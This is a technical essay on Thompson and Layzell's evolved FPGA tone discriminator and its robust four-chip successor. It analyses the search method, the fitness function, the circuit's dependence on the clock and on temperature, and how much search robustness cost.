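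Neither Girault nor Gordon and Bentley say whether the four chips shared one oscillator or had one each. With a shared oscillator, every chip would receive the same frequency, and a circuit that works only at that frequency could still get a perfect score. Separate oscillators would differ slightly in frequency, particularly if they sat beside chips at different temperatures, so selection would favour circuits that tolerate the difference.

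This matters more than it would for an ordinary counter, because the final circuit's output depended on whether a count of clock ticks was odd or even. One extra tick in 3,000, a change of 0.03%, makes an even count odd. Quartz oscillators commonly keep within about 0.01% of their stated frequency, or 0.3 of a tick over this interval, which could be enough to change the count in some cycles unless another part of the circuit compensates. Even with a perfect clock, the count can differ by one from cycle to cycle if the clock is independent of the tone generator and the high half does not last a whole number of ticks. Running the finished circuit at 5.9 and 6.1 MHz would be a simple check, but neither the slides nor Gordon and Bentley report one.

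### A search that keeps one circuit

The 1996 program bred a population of fifty circuits, but in 2000 the program kept only one, using a method that Girault identifies as a (1+1) evolution strategy. In this method, one parent produces one offspring, and the program keeps one of them. A single parent rules out crossover, so random mutation is the only source of change. Gordon and Bentley note that researchers who study neutral mutations often use evolution strategies because the absence of crossover makes the results easier to analyse.

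Thompson and Layzell started the search from a new random circuit, whereas the 1998 experiment had started from the old population. They generated 75,679 random circuits before finding one with above-average fitness, which scored 0.43. The final circuit therefore did not inherit any dependence on the chip used in 1996.

From there, according to Girault, the procedure was as follows:

1. Load the parent onto all four chips and measure its score over 50 test tones.
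2. Pick one of the 100 cells at random, pick one of that cell's ten multiplexers (the switches that select which signal passes), and set it to a different input. Do this three times, making the same changes on every chip.
3. Measure the offspring's score over 24 tones.
4. If the offspring scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise, undo the three changes.
5. If fifteen offspring have failed to replace their parent, reset all four chips and load the parent again.
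6. Repeat from step 2 until the user decides to stop.

Silva and Floriano describe the same three changes and also say that a person decides when to stop, but they write that the program keeps the old circuit when the new one is better. They also write that it undoes the mutations when the new circuit is worse, so the starting circuit would never change. This must be a slip, and Girault's version is the one that would work.

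Because the program makes three changes at a time, it discards a helpful change if another made with it does serious damage. But it can also make two changes in one step that are useful only together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three of the 1,000 multiplexers, even before counting the possible settings of each, so the program could try only a tiny fraction of any one parent's possible offspring.

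The program accepted offspring that tied with their parent, which lets the circuit drift through neutral mutations, as the 1996 population had. But the scores came from measured voltages, and noise makes exact ties rare. If a mutation has no real effect, the offspring will usually score slightly above or below its parent because of noise, so whether the program keeps it is a matter of chance.

The different test lengths also affect the comparison. If the noise is independent from one tone to the next, a 24-tone average is about 44% noisier than a 50-tone average. The score is the lowest of four chip readings, and extra noise lowers that minimum on average. An offspring exactly as good as its parent is therefore slightly more likely to score below it than above it, which helps protect a working circuit from gradual damage.

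In Girault's outline, however, the program gives a parent the 50-tone test only once, before the first offspring. He doesn't say whether it retested an offspring that became the parent. If the new parent kept its 24-tone score, a lucky reading became the standard for later offspring, and the search could reject circuits that were just as good. The recorded score could also rise gradually without any real improvement. A new, longer test of the final circuit would remove that doubt.

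In 1996 the program reset the chip before every candidate, but Girault mentions a reset only after fifteen failures. Between resets, the program made three changes or undid them, so flip-flops and feedback loops may have carried their state from one candidate to the next. A bad offspring could leave a loop in a state that lowered the scores of later candidates until a reset cleared it. Resets must have been frequent, since the program rejected about 97% of the offspring. But leftover state could also help a circuit pass a test that it would fail after a reset. A user would have to switch the circuit on first, so the final test should start from a reset, and should probably be repeated after many resets.

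The search had no target score or fixed number of generations, so it ended when the user was satisfied. If the user based that decision on the same readings that guided selection, those readings are not an independent test of the result.

### The score

The score rewards a large difference between the average outputs for the two tones, subtracts a penalty for needless changes of output, and takes the result from the worst of the four chips. Silva and Floriano give the full formula:

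```
E(c) = (1/2T) × | (sum of i(c,t) over S1) − (sum of i(c,t) over S10) | − P(c)

P(c) = w × (1/2T) × (sum over all T tests of max(R(c,t) − 1, 0))

F    = the smallest of E(1), E(2), E(3), E(4)
```

Here c is the chip number, t is the test number and T is the total number of tests. S1 is the set of 1 kHz tests and S10 is the set of 10 kHz tests. As in 1996, i(c,t) is an integrator reading proportional to the chip's average output voltage during the test. Silva and Floriano don't define R(c,t), but they say the penalty applies to outputs that oscillate many times while the input stays the same, so R is presumably the number of times the output changes during a test. Subtracting 1 leaves one change unpenalized, which the circuit needs when a new tone begins. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, but Silva and Floriano don't give its value. Girault's version of the formula has the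 same first term and the same minimum, but no penalty.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts combine. Suppose that there are 24 tests, twelve for each tone, that the integrator reading equals the average output in volts, and that w is 0.1. A perfect circuit gives 0 volts for one tone and 5 volts for the other, so its score on each chip is (12 × 5) / 48, or 1.25. For the imperfect candidate below, "extra changes" is the number of output changes beyond the one allowed per test, added up over all 24 tests.

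| Chip | Average output, 1 kHz | Average output, 10 kHz | Tone difference term | Extra changes | Penalty | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 V | 4.9 V | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.0 V | 5.0 V | 1.25 | 24 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 V | 4.5 V | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 V | 4.6 V | 0.90 | 48 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

On chip 4, the tone difference term is 12 × (4.6 − 1.0) / 48 = 0.90 and the penalty is 0.1 × 48 / 48 = 0.10. The candidate's fitness is 0.80, the lowest of the four scores.

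If a mutation made the circuit perfect on chips 1, 2 and 3 but left chip 4 unchanged, the fitness would stay at 0.80, and the program would keep the mutation only because it accepts ties. If another mutation then raised the score on chip 4 to 0.85 but lowered the score on chip 3 from 1.25 to 0.82, the fitness would rise to 0.82, and the program would keep that mutation too. The circuit can therefore get worse on the better chips, as long as its score on each of them doesn't fall below the old minimum.

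The penalty may also have served the same purpose as the 1996 constants k1 and k2, which kept the population from getting stuck on circuits that copied their input to their output. The formula from 2000 has no such constants, but a copying circuit's output changes twice in every input cycle, so the penalty removes its advantage.

The size of w matters, though. If each test lasts half a second, as in 1996, and R counts every change, then with the example's values a circuit that copies its input would score about −275, while one whose output never changes would score 0. At one stage of the 1996 experiment, the best circuit copied the 10 kHz tone, and a penalty this large would have kept evolution from passing through that stage. So the real weight was probably much smaller, or R counted something rarer than every change.

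The formula takes the absolute value separately for each chip, so it allows the loophole described earlier, in which a circuit has opposite polarities on different chips. The final circuit does not seem to have used this loophole, because Girault describes only one polarity, low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz.

### What the final circuit did

The final circuit scored 6.17, compared with 0.43 for the random circuit at the start. The score is the minimum over four chips, so every chip must have scored at least 6.17 in that measurement. Neither set of slides gives the highest possible score, so it is unclear how close the circuit came to perfection. The score is in the integrator's units. With equal numbers of the two tones, the first term of the formula is a quarter of the difference between the average readings for the two tones, so those averages must have differed by at least 24.7 units on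 every chip.

Girault's description of the behaviour is more informative. He reports that the circuit "works perfectly" from −27° to 60°, evidently in Celsius. The 1996 circuit had faltered on one tone at 23.5 °C and on the other at 43.0 °C, both well inside that range. Davidson gave a range of −20 °C to 80 °C for typical microprocessors. The new circuit worked below the bottom of that range, but Girault does not claim that it worked up to 80 °C.

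Silva and Floriano say instead that the circuit works "almost perfectly" and withstands changes of temperature. They do not describe any errors. They may have written "almost" because of a delay that Girault also mentions: when the input tone changes, the output takes several cycles to follow. At 1 kHz the delay is several milliseconds, whereas the 1996 circuit switched with no perceptible delay. The score was based on an average over half a second, which a few milliseconds barely affect, so there was almost no selection pressure to remove the delay. The delay would limit the data rate if the circuit were used to decode data sent as changes of frequency, as Thompson had suggested in 1996.

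Girault counts 101 basic gates, 12 multiplexers and 10 flip-flops in the circuit. That is 123 elements in an area of 100 cells, so he must be counting parts inside the cells, and his total cannot be compared with the 32 cells of the original circuit. He says a conventional design would be easy to make but "much bigger", and gives none for comparison.

A rough estimate makes it doubtful that evolution saves much silicon when a clock is available. A counter that separates 300 ticks from 3,000 can use ten flip-flops, the last of which turns on at tick 512. With a few more to hold the answer and detect the start of each cycle, the whole design would need perhaps thirteen flip-flops and a few dozen gates. The evolved circuit saves a few flip-flops but probably uses more gates. Thompson's 1996 claim that evolution had saved a lot of silicon was about a circuit without a clock, for which no such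 simple design exists.

### How far the tests go

Girault gives a temperature range for the circuit but doesn't say whether Thompson and Layzell tested it throughout that range. They might have heated and cooled one chip, or all four, from one end of the range to the other. Or they might have seen the circuit work only in the conditions in which it evolved, with one chip at −27 °C, another at 60 °C and two at temperatures in between. Only the first kind of test would include temperatures that weren't used during evolution.

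Neither Girault nor Silva and Floriano report a test on a held-out chip or a separate test of supply voltage. Gordon and Bentley's reference to the operational envelope suggests that the voltage may have differed among the four chips. If so, the circuit was selected to work at those voltages, and passing on all four chips would not show where it begins to fail.

The closest thing to a held-out test is a simulation in PSpice, a commercial circuit simulator that was not used during evolution. Gordon and Bentley report that the evolved design behaved exactly the same in PSpice's digital mode as on the real chips. A digital simulator treats each gate as an ideal logic element with a delay, and leaves out heat, electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells and disturbances on the power lines. If the design works there, it can't need any of these effects to tell the tones apart. The 1996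 circuit contained cells that affected the output without being connected to it, and a digital simulator would not have reproduced their influence.

The simulation is good evidence that a new XC6216 would run the circuit correctly. In one respect it is better than a test on a fifth chip, which might share some physical peculiarity with the first four. But one simulation uses one set of delays. If the circuit depends on one signal arriving before another, it could work with the simulator's delays and fail on a chip where the order is reversed. Repeating the simulation with many random sets of delays would test this. Gordon and Bentley mention that the design was simulated but do not say which delays Thompson and Layzell used or whether they varied them.

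Thompson inferred from the simulation that evolution can find circuits that people would not normally consider but that still work as digital designs, which implies that they are robust and don't depend on a particular technology. The circuit's agreement with the simulator supports the claim that it works as a digital design. Its independence from the technology is a prediction, since the reported hardware tests all used XC6216 chips. Building the same network of gates on another manufacturer's FPGA would test this directly.

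It is also unclear how reliably the method works. Girault describes one starting circuit, one search and one final circuit, and neither he nor Silva and Floriano say how many runs Thompson and Layzell made. A single success shows that the method can produce such a circuit, but not how often. If they made only one run, its success would not be very surprising even if the method fails nine times out of ten. If they made several and the paper described the best, the success rate could be lower still. The number of runs matters most to an engineer who wants to use the method on a new problem, since it does not affect how well this circuit performed on the four chips.

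The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the four chips from the effect of the clock. Compared with the 1996 experiment, it changed both at once, along with the search method and the score. It lacked a comparison with a circuit evolved on one chip with a clock. If such a circuit had also worked from −27 °C to 60 °C, the clock would explain most of the robustness. If it had used the clock for only part of its timing and failed under other conditions, that would show that selection across several chips made evolution rely on the clock.

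## What did the circuits depend on before and after robustness was selected for?

The original tone discriminator measured time with something not shown in a diagram of its logic. Thompson and Layzell spent months looking for it, but their 1999 analysis ruled out most candidates without identifying the right one. The robust circuit of 2000 had a clock available, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour, so the two circuits seem to have depended on quite different things. It is harder to establish that selection across several chips caused the change.

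Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit to find out whether it was likely to fail suddenly after working normally for a long time. Even a simple circuit with feedback can do this with no outside cause. Each test tone in the 1996 run lasted half a second, and evolution can't select against a failure that never happens during a test. Test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, as Layzell had noted in 1998, so to see a signal inside the chip they had to route it through extra connections to a pin. Sometimes this altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working.

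### Timing a pulse while idle

Thompson and Layzell first assumed provisionally that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram and divide it into parts A, B and C. The diagram contained several feedback loops with no clock to control them, so they didn't expect it to capture everything. But it allowed one firm prediction, because in many of the gates a single input can determine the output, as a 0 does in an AND gate. When the tone went high, a cascade of such gates would break every loop in parts A and B within 20 nanoseconds, and both parts would then hold fixed values until the tone went low again.

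Part C supplies the output. While part B holds its fixed values, a multiplexer in part C selects its own output, fed back through an even number of inversions with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. This loop can hold a 0 or a 1 indefinitely, so it can keep the previous answer on the output pin.

In measurements, the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and the right answer appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The circuit also worked on single pulses, although evolution had never required this. One short pulse switched the output high, further short pulses left it high, and one long pulse switched it low. The length of the low intervals made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side of a pulse was enough. In effect, the circuit measured the width of the high half of the wave, which was 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz.

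The logic diagram shows, however, that parts A and B do nothing for almost all of that time, and the output showed that part C was static too. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways. A chip of this type draws more power when its internal voltages are changing, but its power consumption fell to the idle level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to a pin one at a time, and observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still told the pulses apart. None of these signals changed during a pulse. Very brief spikes, or glitches, could still have been circulating and dying out before they reached the pin, so the researchers built a glitch detector out of two cells. It found nothing in any loop.

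They also tried to reproduce the behaviour outside the FPGA. In the PSpice simulator, they varied the delays and stray capacitances extensively, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the pulses. The simulation did confirm that the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, since the FPGA makes its gates out of multiplexers, and imitated the relative delays, but that version didn't work either.

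### What they ruled out, and what they guessed

Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the evolutionary run, when they went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, even though the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had made changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell's logic function ignored. Such a change can alter a signal's electrical surroundings without altering the logic.

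Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit. When the tone goes low, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well and reproduced it in simulation. They found that the delays on the connections from part A to the other two parts were crucial. These delays also explain why some cells had affected the 1996 circuit without any path to its output. All of those cells lay on or beside the connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as disturbing the cells.

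That left the question of how the length of the pulse could affect the way part A started. They ruled out four explanations:

- **Glitches**, circulating unseen around the loops.
- **Beat frequencies**, the slow rhythm that two fast oscillations produce when their frequencies differ slightly.
- **Metastability**, in which a logic element hovers between 0 and 1 before it settles.
- **Self-heating**, in which a chip warms as it switches and cools while idle, so that its temperature could record how long it had been idle.

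They guessed that some unknown parasitic capacitance, an unintended store of charge in the chip's wiring or transistors, slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. The failed reconstructions don't count heavily against this, because a digital simulation normally treats capacitance as extra delay, not as charge that leaks away, and separate chips have different capacitances and leakage from those inside an FPGA. The power measurements wouldn't have revealed such a leak either, because it could be very small. With made-up but plausible values, a current of 0.1 nanoamps would change the voltage on a 10-femtofarad wire by one volt in 100 microseconds.

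The guess that the store was a capacitance also fits the earlier temperature results. As a rule of thumb, leakage currents in silicon double with every 10 °C. On a hot chip the charge would drain sooner, so a shorter pulse would count as long and the dividing line between the tones would move to a higher frequency, as Thompson had seen in 1996. The size of the shift roughly matches too. Over 12 °C the rule predicts a rise by a factor of about 2.3, and the upper edge of the unsteady band had risen by a factor of more than 2.2. This doesn't prove the guess, since other processes in a chip also speed up with heat.

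Thompson and Layzell did not know where the charge was, and were not sure that charge was responsible at all. They were more confident about the circuit's long-term behaviour. Every high half of the wave forces the logic back to the same state, so a slow internal disorder has little chance to build up. This argument works well for the logic but less well for ageing, because nobody can predict how an unidentified physical effect will change over ten years.

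### The clocked circuit

The robust circuit that Thompson and Layzell presented in 2000 used its clock and worked in PSpice, where the original had failed. Gordon and Bentley add that the simulated waveforms contained many transients, which are brief signal changes that die away as the gates settle. Conventional clocked circuits produce transients too, but these are harmless if they end before the next tick. At 6 MHz the ticks are 167 nanoseconds apart. If each cell takes 5 nanoseconds, a signal can pass through 33 cells between ticks, or 25 if heat and a slow chip lengthen the delays by 30%, so a clocked circuit is safe if its longest path is shorter than this. But if the evolved circuit also had loops that bypassed the clock, a transient could enter one and change what it held. Gordon and Bentley don't say whether it had any such loops.

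The match with PSpice shows that the circuit was digital, but not that the clock controlled all of it, because a digital simulator can also model unclocked loops. Gordon and Bentley describe an earlier experiment in which Thompson used such a simulator to evolve a network of fast, unclocked gates that oscillated at a low frequency. The timing of such a network depends on its gate delays, which the simulator models.

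Partly because of the transients, Thompson thought that people would not normally consider such a design. This agrees with a broader hypothesis in Thompson (1999), *Explorations in design space*, that conventional methods keep to constrained regions of the possible circuits and never consider most of the others. The transients are only modest support for this hypothesis, because quite ordinary designs can also produce many of them.

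Girault's account, in which one cell flips at each tick while the tone is high, can't be the whole mechanism, because the cell records only whether the count was odd or even, and 3,000 and 300 are both even. Whether the count is odd or even also depends on the exact frequencies. If the later equipment produced the same tones as in 1996, the high half of the faster tone, at 10.416 kHz, lasts 288 ticks of a 6 MHz clock. The high half of the slower tone lasts about 2,879 ticks if its frequency was exactly 1.0420 kHz, but 2,880 if it was 1.0416 kHz, a tenth of the faster tone's frequency. The rest of the circuit must somehow turn odd and even counts into a reliable answer, which may be why the output took several cycles to follow a change of tone.

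### Could anybody explain it?

Silva and Floriano wrote on their slides that nobody could explain exactly why the robust circuit worked, and in their conclusions that such circuits are not easy to model and "simply work". The claim about modelling is wrong for this circuit, because the PSpice simulation matched it.

Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as an explanation. A working digital simulation lets anyone pause the circuit at any moment, read every signal and trace each change back to its cause. That is a complete explanation in one sense, and nobody could have given it for the original circuit, where the chain of causes ended at an unidentified physical effect. But a list of several thousand signal changes doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates distinguishes the tones, or why it is reliable. Engineers usually want an explanation that gives each part a job,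 such as counting, comparing or storing the answer. Thompson and Layzell had warned in 1999 that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs, in which case no explanation of that kind exists. Silva and Floriano may have meant only this, though they don't say so. Gordon and Bentley don't name any part of the robust circuit that Thompson and Layzell had failed to explain.

Sekanina (2005) similarly argued in his habilitation thesis that evolved systems can meet their specifications even though we generally don't understand how or why they compute, and that we therefore can't classify them as computing mechanisms. This seems to fit the original discriminator, whose essential step happened while all its logic was static. It is harder to apply to the robust circuit, which has an ordinary description in gates and flip-flops, even if that description doesn't help anyone understand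 it.

Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, their written report on the same experiment, also suggest that evolution produces circuits with characteristics that no other method can generate. The robust circuit doesn't support a claim this strong, because an engineer could copy its gates by hand or design a conventional counter for the same task.

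A digital description of the circuit is useful even if no one can explain how the circuit works. The 1999 argument about long-term behaviour doesn't apply to the robust circuit, which needs several cycles to respond and so must store information between cycles. But by Girault's count it has ten flip-flops, which can hold only 1,024 combinations of values. If nothing else in the circuit stores information, an engineer could simulate it from each combination and check that it always recovers. Unclocked loops would add combinations, but the simulator could include those too.

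### Does selection favour whatever stays constant?

After selection for robustness, the circuits depended on the clock, which stayed constant across the test conditions while the physics of the chips varied. A worked example shows that it is only partly right to say that selection favours whatever stays constant.

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the frequencies of the two tones. The first circuit has a steady 1 MHz clock. The high half of a 1 kHz wave lasts 500 ticks and that of a 10 kHz wave lasts 50, however fast or slow the cells are. The circuit treats anything over 160 ticks as the 1 kHz tone. A second circuit replaces the clock with a loop of 100 cells, one of which inverts the signal. At 5 nanoseconds per cell, the signal goes round the loop in 500 nanoseconds and returns to its starting value after two laps, so the loop also completes one cycle per microsecond.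 The example ignores the extra cells needed for counting. A third circuit has a charge that takes 160 microseconds to leak away at 20 °C, and the leak rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

| | −27 °C | 20 °C | 60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed delay per cell | 3.5 ns | 5 ns | 6.5 ns |
| Clock ticks, 1 kHz and 10 kHz | 500 and 50 | 500 and 50 | 500 and 50 |
| Loop cycles, 1 kHz and 10 kHz | 714 and 71 | 500 and 50 | 385 and 38 |
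| Time for the charge to drain | about 4,200 µs | 160 µs | 10 µs |

The circuit that relies on leaking charge fails at both temperature extremes. At −27 °C the charge has not drained by the end of either pulse, and at 60 °C it drains before the end of both, so the circuit gives the same output for both tones. Scoring circuits by their worst chip would eliminate it. The loop drifts a good deal, but its counts stay on the correct sides of 160 at all three temperatures, so it scores the same as the clock and selection does not favor either.

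Selection acts on the output, so it removes reliance on a drifting resource only if the drift makes the output wrong in a condition the experimenter tests. If the tones had been as close as 1 kHz and 1.1 kHz, a loop whose delays varied by 30% either way could not have distinguished them unless something else corrected for the variation, and the clock would have had a real advantage.

A circuit can also depend on a resource that is constant across all the tests but that a user would not want it to rely on. In the 1996 run, the high and low halves of each wave were equally long. The evolved circuit measured only the high half, and the score did not penalize this. A 1 kHz wave with 50-microsecond highs and 950-microsecond lows should therefore give the answer for 10 kHz. Adding chips and temperatures does not fix this weakness if every chip receives the same kind of wave. The robust circuit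 may have had the same weakness, because the cell in Girault's account flips only while the input is high.

The number of clock ticks in each half-cycle could have been another such constant, if the clock and the tones came from very stable sources. Features shared by every XC6216 are also constant across chips. The robust circuit probably didn't need any analogue feature of that kind, because its behaviour matched the PSpice simulation. The match doesn't make dependence on the tick count unlikely, though, because the simulated clock may have had the same frequency as the real one.

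A clock is less constant than in the example, because its ticks reach different parts of a chip at slightly different times. This effect, called clock skew, can vary between chips. Gordon and Bentley describe in *Evolving Hardware* how Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues added adjustable delays to a circuit that generates test patterns for memory chips. Evolution set the delays on each chip to compensate for skew and other timing differences, and in simulation this raised the proportion of usable chips by almost 50%. Ordinary clocked designs avoid the problem by leaving some slack between ticks, which an evolved circuit may not have.

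### How to tell whether the clock mattered

Gordon and Bentley do not report any runs with the clock off or at a different frequency, so it is unclear how much of the robust circuit's timing came from the clock.

Switching the clock off is the simpler test, but a failure could be misleading. A circuit might measure time with a loop of cells and use the clock only to store the answer in a single flip-flop. It would fail without the clock, even though the clock played no part in the measurement. Success would be more informative, because it would show that the circuit didn't need the clock.

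Changing the clock frequency separates these cases. Suppose the robust circuit counts clock ticks and sets the boundary between slow and fast tones at about 950 ticks, roughly the geometric mean of 300 and 3,000. With a 6 MHz clock, that boundary is at about 3.2 kHz. Halving the clock frequency should move it to about 1.6 kHz, and doubling the clock frequency should move it to about 6.3 kHz. If the circuit uses cell delays for timing instead, the boundary should stay where it is. If the boundary moves by a smaller proportion than the clock frequency does, the circuit probably uses both the clock and cell delays. The experimenter would need to sweep the input across many frequencies, as Thompson did in 1996, because a circuit tested only on the two original tones might pass at all three clock speeds.

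Testing much smaller changes, just large enough to turn an even count into an odd one, would show whether the circuit relied on an almost exact ratio between the clock and tone frequencies.

The reported temperature range is indirect evidence of what the circuit depended on. If the circuit worked from −27 °C to 60 °C, it can't have relied on anything like the leaking charge in the example, which would drain about 400 times as fast at the hot end as at the cold end. A loop of cells could have worked across the same range, so the temperatures alone don't show that the circuit used the clock for timing.

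### Removed, or moved?

Selection across chips and temperatures can be described as stopping evolution from exploiting accidents of the silicon. This is well supported for analogue effects, because the circuit still worked in a simulator that doesn't model them.

No circuit can tell these tones apart without some measure of time, so if the earlier circuit relied on leaking charge, removing that dependence meant finding another timer. On the available evidence, the dependence seems to have moved, probably to the clock, rather than disappeared. Engineers accept a clock because someone specifies its frequency and can replace it if it drifts, whereas nobody specifies the leakage of a stray capacitance. For cell delays, the manufacturer specifies only a maximum. That is enough for a conventional design, which works as long as the real delays are shorter, but a loop used as a timer needs its delay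 to stay near a particular value.

Selection for robustness may not fully explain the move to clocked behaviour, since the 1996 circuit had no clock. Gordon and Bentley describe an earlier experiment in which Thompson let evolution determine how closely a robot controller followed its clock. The evolved controller mixed clocked and unclocked behaviour, even though it did not have to work on several chips at several temperatures. Evolution can therefore make some use of a clock without that pressure.

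Some uses of a clock are also unacceptable to an engineer. A circuit that counts roughly a thousand ticks will work with any ordinary oscillator, but one that needs exactly 2,880 would still depend on an accidental property of the laboratory's signal generator.

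## How much extra search did robustness cost?

The original run tested about 250,000 candidates on a single chip, but there is no confirmed count for the four-chip search published in 2000, so the two totals can't be compared directly. A full comparison would also include the time needed to test each candidate and the equipment used.

### The original run

Thompson's program tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 candidates. At five seconds each, the tests took 14.5 days, which agrees with the two to three weeks he reported for the whole experiment. Calculating and saving data took a little more time, and loading the circuits onto the chip took almost none. The tone generator, the integrator, the FPGA and its interface fitted on one plug-in card in a desktop computer. Thompson worked on another project while the experiment ran.

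The run also lasted longer than necessary. The last visible improvement came around generation 4,100, after 205,000 tests and about 12 days.

Adapting the population to a new region of the chip took only 2% as many tests, 5,000 in about 7 hours. This tuned the circuit for one more region without making it robust. If a new chip were no harder than a new region, tuning a hundred chips one after another would take 29 days, whereas a robust circuit has to be evolved only once, however many chips it is later copied to.

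### Four chips in turn, or all at once

Testing every candidate on four chips in turn would have taken 20 seconds per candidate, and the original run would have lasted 58 days. With ten chips, it would have lasted 145 days. Testing all the chips at once keeps the run at 14.5 days, so Thompson said his plan would not slow evolution down.

The serial figure applies only if four chips are already at four temperatures. An experimenter with only one chip would have to heat and cool it. Suppose each change takes five minutes, and the program tests a whole generation at one temperature before moving to the next. Three changes per generation would add 52 days to the 58.

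Parallel testing still uses four times as much hardware to test the same number of candidates. Those four chips could have run four separate searches instead of one search for a robust circuit.

Serial testing can be much faster than this if the worst chip determines the score, as it did in 2000. Once an offspring scores below its parent's recorded score on one chip, its overall score can't match the parent's, so the program can reject it without testing it on the other chips. The program in 2000 rejected about 97% of offspring. If all of those had failed on the first chip tried, the average would have been 1.09 chip tests per offspring instead of four. The real saving would be smaller, since some offspring pass on the first chip and fail on a later one. The 1996 program couldn't have taken this shortcut so easily, because it needed a score for each of its fifty circuits to rank them.

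### When loading a circuit is slow

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) describe evolving unclocked circuits on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Each upload took about 3.5 seconds. They called this delay by far their most limiting obstacle and said they could not make up for it by running identical FPGAs in parallel.

This probably doesn't contradict Thompson, whose claim seems to be about a different way of using several chips. An experimenter can save time by testing several candidates at once, one on each chip. The scores are then comparable only if the chips behave alike, and Whitley and colleagues found that theirs did not. Thompson wanted to put the same candidate on every chip, which keeps the scores comparable even if the chips differ, because every candidate is tested on the same set. His method takes the same time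 as testing on one chip.

Slow uploads can still undermine his argument. Let u be the upload time, t the test time and n the number of chips. The time per candidate is then:

```
chips in turn                  n × (u + t)
uploads in turn, tests overlap n × u + t
everything in parallel         u + t
```

The second line applies when one computer has to load the chips one after another over a shared connection. For 250,000 candidates, four chips and five-second tests, the totals are as follows:

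| | Negligible upload time | 3.5-second uploads |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 14.5 days | 24.6 days |
| Four chips in turn | 58 days | 98 days |
| Uploads in turn, tests overlapping | 14.5 days | 55 days |
| Everything in parallel | 14.5 days | 24.6 days |

So with iCE40 upload times, parallel testing adds no time only if the uploads run in parallel too.

Whitley and colleagues also suggest that Thompson's uploads in the 1990s were about as slow as theirs. The 1996 paper contradicts this, and so does the length of his run. With 3.5-second uploads, his run would have taken 24.6 days, but he gave three weeks as the upper figure.

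Loading configurations was a problem in the 2000 experiment, though. According to Silva and Floriano, some of its four FPGAs received their configurations through a slow serial interface, so the program rewrote only the parts that a mutation had changed. This suited the search because each offspring differed from its parent in at most three multiplexer settings, and undoing a failed change meant restoring only those settings.

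### The recorded effort

The table gives the known figures for each stage. Gordon and Bentley give no generation count or running time for the 1998 experiment.

| Experiment | Chips per candidate | Candidates | Test time per candidate | Total test time | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, original run | 1 | 250,000 | 5 s | 14.5 days | 2–3 weeks |
| 1996, new region | 1 | 5,000 | 5 s | 7 hours | none given |
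| 1998 | 5 | none given | none given | unknown | none given |
| 2000, search for a starting circuit | probably 4 | 75,679 | none given | 2.1 days at 2.4 s each | none given |
| 2000, evolution | 4 | unconfirmed | 2.4 s | unknown | none given |

The total test times are calculated from other figures. The 2.4 seconds for 2000 is the 24 tones per offspring in Girault's slides multiplied by the 100 milliseconds that Silva and Floriano give for each tone. It excludes resets, reloading and any longer tests of the parent.

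Each test in 2000 took about half as long as in 1996, so the program could have tested about 520,000 candidates in the 14.5 days that the original run needed for 250,000. But each test occupied four chips, so a candidate used 9.6 seconds of chip time, nearly twice as much as in 1996.

Shorter tones cut the testing time for the same search to a fifth, since 24 half-second tones would have taken 12 seconds instead of 2.4. The result in 2000 shows that 2.4 seconds of testing can be enough, at least when the circuit has a clock. But the shorter tests may have made the scores noisier, in which case the search may have needed more candidates.

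Simulating the circuits instead of testing them on chips would have been impractical. Silva and Floriano report that the PSpice simulation of the final circuit ran more than 60,000 times slower than the real circuit on a 233 MHz Pentium. At that speed, one 2.4-second test would take 40 hours, and testing as many candidates as in 1996 would take more than 1,100 years. Computers are now far faster, but in 2000 the slowness of simulation made the extra hardware worth having.

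The cost of the equipment is harder to estimate because none of the accounts give prices. Each of the four FPGAs needed an integrator, a counter of output changes, and some means of holding it at its own temperature. The apparatus also needed different power supplies, and one 6 MHz crystal supplied the clock to all four chips.

Checking the finished circuit added comparatively little time. Silva and Floriano report that it ran for 24 hours without an unwanted change of output and still worked when cooled to −50 °C. A day-long test would take too long to run on every candidate, but only the finished circuit needed it.

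### Why a direct comparison would mislead

Even a confirmed count for 2000 would not show how much extra search was needed to make the circuit robust, because too much else changed between 1996 and 2000.

The clock probably made the task easier. Without it, the search might have needed many more candidates to find a circuit that worked on all four chips, so a direct comparison probably understates how much extra search robustness required. The change from a population of fifty to a single parent could have raised or lowered the number of candidates tested. A single-parent search wastes no tests on poor members of a population, but it has no second design to fall back on if it gets stuck.

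The score also changed, and now included a penalty for needless changes of output. Silva and Floriano add that the weight of this penalty was zero at first, so somebody presumably raised it during the run. If so, part of the search went into meeting a requirement that has little to do with chips or temperatures.

The starting point matters most for the 1998 experiment, which began with a population that could already tell the tones apart. The tests that produced that population should be counted as part of the search. If Thompson had needed only a few hundred more generations, robustness would have seemed to take very little extra search, but only because an earlier experiment had already evolved the tone discrimination.

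The stopping rules differed too. The 1996 total includes about 900 generations without visible improvement, whereas in 2000 the user decided when to stop.

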